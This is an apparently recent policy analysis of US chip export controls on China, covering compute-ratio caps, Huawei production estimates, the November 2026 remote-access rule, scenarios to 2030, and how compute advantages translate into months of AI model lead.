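The rule can't restrict China's compute any further once permitted sales reach zero. If the American base stops at 20 million B300 equivalents, BIS can refuse every licence and China will still be 500,000 over the cap. Washington would then have to catch more smugglers, cut off rentals, slow Chinese chip factories or get American companies to build faster. At 10 to 1, offsetting that excess would take 5 million more B300 equivalents in the United States. More generally, BIS can hold China at a cap only while the compute China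 gets without legal sales grows no faster than American compute.

Permitted sales are also a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either one causes a proportionally large error in sales. If BIS expected an American base of 30 million and it turned out to be 27 million, BIS should have licensed sales of 200,000, less than half of what it did license.

Washington can't take the extra chips back, so the effect of a bad estimate lasts as long as the chips do. Suppose BIS licensed 500,000 and the American base reached only 20 million. China would have 3 million, a ratio of 6.7 to 1. Even if China added nothing more, the ratio would not return to 10 to 1 until the American base reached 30 million or some Chinese chips wore out. BIS could compensate by licensing fewer chips in later years, but only if the formula allowed any sales then. Licensing too few chips is much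 easier to fix, because companies can sell more the next year. That is a good reason to license sales in quarterly batches and stop when American construction falls behind, though chipmakers that plan production many months ahead would dislike it.

### China's own chips

Analysts still disagree about how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025. The Commerce Department estimated 200,000, while a figure of 800,000 is usually attributed to SemiAnalysis. But McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. He uses 800,000 himself as a deliberately high assumption, double the highest public estimate he had found. IFP credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 146,000 B300 equivalents, which would be about 730,000 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis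 may have revised its forecast during the year. Moolenaar's bill would have officials set export limits using estimates like these.

The dispute matters more for Nvidia's sales than for the national ratio. Measured by TPP, 200,000 of the 910Cs equal 40,000 B300s, and 800,000 equal 160,000. The difference of 120,000 B300s is about a quarter of the permitted sales in the example, but adding it to China's 2.5 million would only lower the ratio before any sales from 12:1 to about 11.5:1. The range of estimates for smuggled chips is several times as wide as that difference.

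Output in 2025 may also be a poor guide to later years. IFP says every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found a processor die from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which Huawei stockpiled before Washington tightened its rules. If so, China might not yet have been making these chips in quantity, and output could fall as the stockpiles ran out. SemiAnalysis expected output to drop to 62,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

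Memory probably explains much of this disagreement. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts the advanced capacity of the chipmaker SMIC at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making the Ascend dies in the firm's baseline forecast would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, so SMIC should be able to make enough processors. Memory is much scarcer. IFP cites a projection that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 40,000 stacks in 2025 to 2.2 million in 2026. IFP bases its figure of 55,000 B300 equivalents on that projection, at eight stacks per chip, and the result is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. Bloomberg's forecast would require nearly three times as much memory, so Huawei would need a large foreign stockpile or chips that use less memory.

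McGuire extends the comparison to 2027. His high case for Huawei doubles his median one:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case (million chips) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Huawei, high case (million chips) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia (million chips) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei goes from making 18% as many chips as Nvidia to 40% as many, yet its share of computing power falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips keep improving. Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best in late 2025, and the two companies' published plans would raise that to 17 times by the second half of 2027. The Ascend 950s that Huawei planned for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C.

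If McGuire is roughly right, Chinese factories alone won't push China over a 10% cap before 2028. His comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, which IFP estimates might add half as much again, but it also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. McGuire and IFP both oppose selling China advanced chips, and low estimates of Chinese output support their claim that the controls work, which could bias their estimates. McGuire's high case reasonably addresses that concern for 2026 and 2027, but it is of little use for 2030, by which time China could have new factories and better machines.

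Washington can influence those later years mainly through its controls on chipmaking equipment. IFP wants to ban all sales of immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines to China. Most Chinese buyers can still get older models, such as the NXT:1980 from the Dutch company ASML, which are good enough to make Huawei's processors and advanced memory. Feith adds that American toolmakers can get around the rules by exporting from their factories abroad, and that Japanese and Dutch companies sell China parts and servicing as well as machines. A ban would have little effect on chip output in its first year, because Chinese factories would still have the machines they had already bought. An official who found China over the cap in 2028 would therefore need to have tightened these controls years earlier, which could have sped up China's own toolmaking.

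### How fast the American base grows

IFP expected American companies to produce 3.67 million B300 equivalents in 2025 and 6.89 million in 2026, counting chips they design and mostly have made in Taiwan. For the 2026 figure, IFP assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow by a factor of 2.3 during the year, from 3.34 million to 7.68 million, an increase of 4.34 million. Nvidia was using 63% of TSMC's capacity for packaging advanced chips, so IFP divided 4.34 million by 0.63 to include other American designers, assuming that they got as much computing power from each unit of capacity as Nvidia did.

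The result depends largely on the factor of 2.3. With a factor of 2, the same method gives 5.3 million chips, and with 2.6 it gives 8.5 million. If three quarters of those chips stay in the United States, as IFP assumes, China's allowance under a 10 to 1 target would differ by about 240,000 chips between the two cases. That is more than twice the gap between SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's forecasts for Huawei in 2026. Officials setting permitted sales would therefore benefit from watching American construction at least as closely as Chinese factories.

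The tightest limit on that construction is the supply of chips. CNAS (2026) found that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck, and quoted an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, as saying TSMC was reaching its limits. The companies are not short of money. The Carnegie Endowment expected America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of the country's GDP. It also found that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but called the American lead "fragile" because grid capacity, permits and political opposition were becoming harder to deal with.

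Political opposition to data centres has since grown. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and its opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

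These votes are local, and a company that loses in one town can try another. If chip supply remains the tightest limit, the votes may only change where the chips go. The effect on the ratio then depends on where that is and how Congress counts chips. An American company that gives up on Ohio and builds in the Emirates lowers the American total if Congress counts by location, but not if it counts by ownership. If local bans pushed enough chips abroad, a cap based on location would shrink China's allowance even though American companies had as many chips as before.

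Sales to China can also reduce the American total if chip factories are already full. The January 2026 rule forbids exports that divert supply from American customers but gives no method for identifying them. IFP proposed checking whether Chinese orders use up inventory that Americans would have bought, or factory capacity that would have made similar or better chips for them. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200 stocks would divert supply at current prices. H200s that Nvidia still has to make are a harder case because they compete with newer chips for memory and packaging.

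Diversion hardly changes the calculation for a 10 to 1 target, though. If every chip sold to China meant one fewer similar chip for American buyers, permitted sales in the example would fall from 500,000 to about 450,000. The effect is much larger when sales run into the millions.

### What large sales would do

In October 2025, IFP estimated what would happen if Nvidia could sell China the half-size B30A. It assumed that China would produce 167,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, and that three quarters of the chips not sold to China would go to the United States and the rest to US partners. Each scenario has one version in which chipmakers expand production to fill Chinese orders and another in which they can't, so other customers get fewer chips.

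IFP's ratios compare only the compute each country gains in 2026. The last column of the table applies them to the invented installed bases used earlier, 10 million in the United States and 1 million in China.

| Policy in 2026 | New compute, US to China, if supply expands | If supply is fixed | Installed bases at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
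| No sales, but smugglers take 4% of American chips | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 | about 10.5 to 1 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 6 or 7 to 1 |
| China stockpiles, buying 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 4 or 5 to 1 |
| All American chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 | 3 or 4 to 1 |

The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% comes from 2024, when Chinese chipmakers stockpiled foreign machines and several suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China.

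Smuggling alone cuts the ratio of new compute by almost two thirds. The 4% figure is based on smugglers taking the same share of American output as in 2024. That share comes to 276,000 B300 equivalents, well above China's own output. At that rate, refusing every licence would roughly preserve a 10 to 1 ratio but do little to widen it.

Legal sales could change the ratio much faster. In the middle scenario, the ratio of installed bases falls from 10:1 to 4:1 or 5:1 in a year. If sales then stopped for a year while American output and smuggling stayed the same, the ratio would recover only to about 5:1 or 6:1. BIS can lower the ratio quickly by granting licences, but can raise it only as fast as American companies build new capacity.

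In December, IFP ran similar scenarios for the H200. It assumed that China would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% as much compute per dollar, and that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. With unrestricted sales, the American advantage in new compute would be between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. Selling the H200 would reduce that advantage less than selling the B30A, partly because the H200 can't do 4-bit arithmetic. The American advantage therefore grows as companies learn to use that format on their Blackwells.

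McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself in any single year until 2028 or 2029, while using only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally and each put its share in one place, each would have a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

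None of this happened. The January rule limited sales to half of American purchases. BIS licensed about 879,000 chips, but few had reached China by the summer. If all 879,000 were as fast as the H200, their total TPP would equal that of about 230,000 B300s. That would fit within the example's 10 to 1 target if the American base reached 30 million, but not if it reached only 25 million. BIS granted the licences without making this calculation because the rule didn't require it.

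### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, renting was the easiest way for a Chinese company to use chips it could not buy. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a customer in Beijing with chips that Nvidia could not have shipped to that customer.

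For about a year, Chinese companies could apparently also buy the chips outright, as long as they kept them abroad. Feith explains that the Biden administration had incorporated its ban on sales to Chinese subsidiaries in third countries into the AI Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, it seems to have suspended the ban as well, which let subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers with Blackwell chips. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

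The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

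The threshold is the 12 million TPP mentioned earlier, or about 200 B300s. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway come to about seven times this very low limit. Morrison Foerster explains that several data centres count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole, so a Chinese company that wanted to rent 670,000 B300 equivalents without a licence would need more than 3,000 separate, unlinked sites. It could not easily train a large model on them.

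The rule also classifies a customer by where its ultimate parent is headquartered rather than where it is registered, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. It covers later changes of use, such as an operator taking on a Chinese tenant after its chips are installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

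A second part of the rule covers smuggling as well as rentals. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks chips are likely to be diverted. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The rule also gives foreign factories such as TSMC's fewer ways to make advanced chips for certain designers without a licence, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

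The first effects were large. In SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Companies often react strongly to a new rule while they work out what it means, so these early effects don't show how well the rule will work in a year or two.

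There are several reasons to doubt that it will stop all the rentals and smuggling:

- The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese customer that hides behind an unrelated front company may get past a seller who makes only routine checks, although the rule demands "robust due diligence".
- It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see in shops and on social media. ByteDance runs one of the largest in the world, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a particular chip was ranking videos or training a language model.
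- It covers overseas data centres but not those that Chinese companies build in the United States, and SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of chips reaching China.
- An operator that already has all the chips it needs may not worry much about future export restrictions.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may challenge them in court. BIS also needs enough staff to enforce the rule. Feith noted in June that BIS was on course to add fewer companies to its Entity List in 2026 than in any year for a decade, and urged Congress to check whether it had enough people and technical expertise.

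If the rule works, it would increase the chip sales to China permitted under a cap that counts compute by who uses it. Suppose that 600,000 of the 1.8 million B300 equivalents China starts with in the example are rented abroad, and that the rule prevents the 200,000 new rentals and ends half of the old ones. China's total without American sales would fall from 2.5 million to 2 million, so permitted sales would double from 500,000 to 1 million. Allowing all those sales would replace rented chips that Washington can have switched off with chips in China that it can't. The ratio would be on target, but the United States would have less control than before. It would be more sensible to treat the formula's result as a maximum, or to count chips inside China more heavily than rented ones.

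### Four outcomes for 2030

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for American policy, counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's.

In the permissive scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict one, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two endings, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

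| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In Rhodium's projection, strict enforcement raises the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. If American compute is unchanged, Chinese companies would have half the compute they otherwise would. Rhodium therefore seems to think that rentals, smuggled chips and H200s would otherwise supply about half of China's usable compute. That share is large but plausible if about a third of the compute is rented abroad.

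By 2030, Chinese chipmaking affects the ratio as much as American policy does. Strict enforcement ends at 5 to 1 if Chinese factories do well, the same as a permissive policy if they do badly. These results don't fully support either side of the argument over whether controls backfire. If strict controls made Chinese chipmaking succeed, Washington would reach 2030 with the same ratio it could have had by making deals, although it would have had a much larger lead in the years before. If Chinese factories perform the same under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the ratio at 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 when they do well, and at 17 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 when they do badly.

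If American compute doubled every year from 2027 to 2030, it would grow 8-fold, and Chinese compute would have to grow about 19-fold for the ratio to fall from 12:1 to 5:1. McGuire's forecasts, in which Huawei's output falls to 1% or 2% of Nvidia's by 2027, make that look unlikely. The slower scenario, which ends at 17:1, requires Chinese compute to grow less than 6-fold. But China would be starting from a small base, and a breakthrough in memory or lithography could make faster growth possible within three years.

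A 10 to 1 target would be hard to hold in most of these cases. Under the permissive policy, the ratio is below 10 to 1 from the start. Under strict enforcement with strong Chinese chipmaking, the ratio would fall below 10 to 1 during 2028 if it declined steadily from 12 to 1, and BIS would by then have no sales left to refuse. Only strict enforcement with weak Chinese chipmaking would keep the ratio above 10 to 1 and leave BIS room to approve chip sales. A 5 to 1 target could hold in three of the four cases, but it would let China have twice as much compute as Moolenaar's 2025 proposal would.

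Once there are no sales left to cut, faster American growth is one of the few things that can still raise the ratio. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and he wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. At 10 to 1, however, the United States has to add ten chips for each one China adds to hold the ratio, so it can't easily offset a rapid Chinese expansion by building more.

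Rhodium thinks the likeliest outcome is a muddled path between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. The administration's record supports this. It reversed itself on the H20 within months in 2025, approved the H200 that December and restricted remote access eleven months later, shortly after a scandal over Huang's relationship with an executive at Megaspeed. So far officials have changed course because of lobbying, negotiations with Beijing and scandal, and never because of a measurement of the ratio. A cap would require them to stop sales when the count reached the limit and resume them when it allowed more.

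## How much of an AI lead a compute advantage buys

Holding a compute ratio would take a lot of effort, and if the aim is better models, the United States seems to get little in return. It has between 7 and 11 times as much compute as China, depending on the count, yet most estimates from 2026 put its best models only six to nine months ahead of China's. Dan Wang, who put the ratio at about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency, gives the same lead.

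### Measuring the gap in months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam and assumes that:

probability of solving a task = σ(θ − δ)

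Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of succeeding. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then plots each model's ability against its release date. The trend line for the leading American models is about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

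An eight-month lead can make a considerable difference in capability. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. But DeepSeek chose those tests, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tasks that weren't public. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics benchmark, but only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private programming tasks. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of just 2.7%. That may be because the Index relied mainly on tests that both countries' models have almost mastered, which show hardly any gap.

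Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Converting a difference in scores into months isn't straightforward, though. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. But Epoch AI separately estimates that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. OpenAI took roughly eight months to make a similar advance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that companies release models in jumps, so measuring from the nearest American model, whether it scored above or below the Chinese one, will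 overstate or understate the lag. The blogger prefers to compare smooth trend lines, as CAISI does.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested only its hacking ability, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests:

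- ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each of which involves turning a flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it in about 20 of the 41 tasks.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished six and seven.

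The institutes did not convert these scores into months, but McGuire did in an interview, CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He put K3 about six months behind in hacking and China six to eight months behind overall. His hacking estimate is rough, because K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. But it fits Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which in October put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in hacking.

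Jake Sullivan also put the AI gap at "six months or so" at Harvard in October, according to *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### From a ratio to a lead

Ten times the compute sounds like an advantage of many years. But developers have increased the compute they use for training so quickly that a tenfold increase takes much less time than that. If the leading developers use g times as much compute each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until its own has grown tenfold to reach the leader's present level. For any ratio R:

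lead in years = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A ratio of 10 to 1 is then worth 2.30 ÷ 1.61 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six for the growth rate, which would make the lead between 15 and 20 months.

That is still about twice the gap the tests show. Better methods explain much of the difference, because they let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* studied 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14), which is nearly a threefold improvement every year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also estimates about threefold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress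 (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's guess of fourfold.

Researchers calculate "effective compute" by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If training compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold advantage in training compute then gives a country a lead of about 10 months, provided both countries get the new methods at the same time.

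The table gives the lead in months for three compute ratios. The last, 3.5 to 1, is Parrack's estimate of the ratio between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart.

| Assumed yearly growth | 10 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute 5×, no better methods | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Training compute 5×, methods 3× | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Training compute 2.5×, methods 3× | 14 | 12 | 7 |
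| Training compute 5×, methods 60× | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With fivefold growth in compute and threefold improvement in methods, the calculation gives leads of 6 to 10 months, close to the 6 to 9 months that most analysts report. A large compute ratio can therefore go with a lead of only a few months, so a short lead doesn't mean the chips made little difference.

Under the same assumptions, doubling the compute ratio always adds about three months to the lead, whether from 5:1 to 10:1 or from 10:1 to 20:1. Moolenaar's move from a 10% cap to a 5% one would therefore add about three months if Washington could enforce it. Loosening the target from 10:1 to 8:1 would shorten the lead by about one month.

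These figures depend on several assumptions:

- A model's ability depends only on the effective compute that went into training it.
- The ratio between the two countries' largest training runs is the same as the ratio in the table.
- Compute grows at the same rate in both countries.
- Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do.

None of these is quite true. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, in November 2025. The calculation would put K2 Thinking a year or more behind, but it scored about the same as a Google model from seven months earlier. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so an error in that figure may explain the mismatch. Training compute can also be a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3, from the American company xAI, scored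 about the same in early 2025, although Epoch AI thinks xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute. R1 had an advantage because it worked through problems at length before answering.

Estimates of progress in methods also vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. Its estimate of about 60-fold a year is far above the others, but it may be more relevant to a country that is catching up. At that rate, a 10 to 1 compute ratio would give a lead of only five months.

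The growth in training compute may slow, because training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top laboratories have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a 10 to 1 ratio would give a lead of 14 months instead of 10. American officials might then report a longer lead even though neither the ratio nor the difference between the models had changed. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could mean a very large difference in ability.

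### Pooling chips in one laboratory

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that national chip totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American model. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, with a larger gap in computing power because American chips are faster. But he thought China could already match training runs of about 100,000 chips, the number xAI used in Memphis, and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

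AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* shows how much a country could gain by pooling its chips. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. But American chips were spread among many owners. Google had about 15% of the world total and OpenAI 5% to 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the paper's scenario, Beijing starts combining two thirds of China's chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project in 2026. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. That is a lead of three to five months if training compute grows fivefold a year, or two to three months if shared progress in methods is included. AI Futures Project itself forecast a lag of three to six months.

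Someone persuaded by this might prefer to limit chip quality, as the SCALE Act would, or cluster size. A big cluster is harder to build with worse chips because it needs more of them. Lennart Heim estimated in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. Washington's apparent limit on H200s per buyer and its threshold for remote access already work against large clusters.

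Such limits work less well inside China, where Beijing could order companies to combine chips they already own. Harithas suggests Beijing could disguise a large cluster's electricity use by building it at an aluminium smelter. A cap on the national total would at least limit how much computing power Beijing could pool, though at a ratio of 10 to 1 the pool might still match that of a single American company.

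Pooling chips also means taking them from companies that are using them to serve customers or train other models. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have done this yet. The White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which looks more like a private company finding compute where it could than a national project with first claim on China's chips.

Harithas himself expects pooling chips to stop working. He thinks current trends imply that a leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could assemble from smuggling, weakened Nvidia chips and its own production. China's total chip supply would then limit even a single project.

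### How many copies each country can run

Heim gives a different reason to care about total compute. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but thought it would matter little if they did. By CAISI's and Epoch AI's measures, they fell slightly short. He compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many or try as many designs. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train leading models, so China can match the amount they use for training. Doing so leaves it with much less for experiments, other developers and running finished models.

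Heim describes AI systems as "virtual employees" and, like Parrack, expects their number to rise in proportion to a country's compute. The American advantage would then appear in drug research, logistics and AI research, where benchmark scores don't measure it.

Most of the evidence for this comes from spending and shortages like those at Zhipu and DeepSeek. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. Wang adds that American labs can earn far more revenue. This suggests Chinese companies would run more AI if they had more chips, but it doesn't show how much more useful work American companies get from theirs. To measure that, economists would need to know how much AI each country's businesses use and what they gain from it.

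China may also get more from each chip. CAISI found that V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Those costs are based on the prices companies charge, which may not match the compute they use. And if Beijing succeeds in spreading AI through its economy, China could get more value from a modest number of AI workers than American companies get from a larger number they use poorly.

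Open-weight models complicate the argument further, because a Chinese developer doesn't need chips to serve customers who download its model and run it elsewhere. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Fedasiuk (2026) says in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI work. Nobody can observe all of that work, so his claim is presumably based on part of it. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

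This weakens Heim's claim that a shortage of compute limits China's influence abroad. It weakens his claim about the economy less, because a factory in Ohio that runs a Chinese model on American chips still adds to the AI work done in America. China also needs chips to run its own models at home. McGuire notes that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on advanced chips, almost all of which are American.

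### Military use

Parrack extends the argument to war. With nine times the compute, he writes, the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers everywhere else. He deduces this from the ratio, and there is little public evidence to test it because military computing is secret.

The K3 tests suggest when more chips would help. If every attempt on the simulated network takes the same compute, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival can make ten times as many attempts. If its model also succeeds in seven attempts out of ten, while the rival's succeeds in one out of ten, it would complete 70 times as many attacks, because the two advantages multiply. But K3 never reached the most serious stage on ExploitBench, so running ten times as many copies might have achieved nothing there. For tasks like that, a few months' lead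 in models could matter more than any number of chips.

Real networks also have defenders, unlike the simulated one. Many military systems hardly use data centres. A drone that recognizes targets with its own small processor doesn't need thousands of B300s while it flies, although its makers may have needed a cluster to train the software. A compute advantage would therefore most plausibly give a military advantage in work that many AI agents can do at once in data centres, such as searching software for flaws or sorting intelligence.

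### Copying

China can also shorten the American lead without more chips, by learning new methods sooner. The earlier calculation, which gave a lead of 10 months at a compute ratio of 10 to 1, assumed that Chinese developers learn each new method immediately. If they learned it only when their own models caught up with the American model that first used it, better methods would not help them catch up, and the lead would be 17 months, the figure for compute alone. The free movement of ideas therefore shortens the American lead by about seven months at that ratio.

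AI Futures Project thinks ideas move easily between the two countries, because developers read each other's papers, experiment with each other's models and hire each other's researchers. It therefore doubts that either country can get far ahead in methods. It also doubts that China could make up for having fewer chips with talent, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many excellent researchers make progress only 25 times as fast, so a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference. That may be too dismissive, because if the same rule held for small increases, four times the talent would make research nearly twice as fast.

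Distillation copies a model's skills by using its answers to hundreds of thousands or millions of questions. The company doing the copying gets many of the benefits of the original training without repeating the experiments behind it. If distillation halved the compute that a Chinese company needed, it would shorten the American lead by about three months, on the same assumptions as before. But a company that relies on distillation has to wait for American models to come out, so distillation can't put China ahead.

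After K3 appeared, a political dispute began over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. He thinks distillation can replace much, but not all, of the training process.

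Fedasiuk accepts that Chinese laboratories have used fraud to extract data from American models but thinks Washington exaggerates how much of their progress this explains. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and says that Moonshot developed its own method of coordinating many agents. He expects that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

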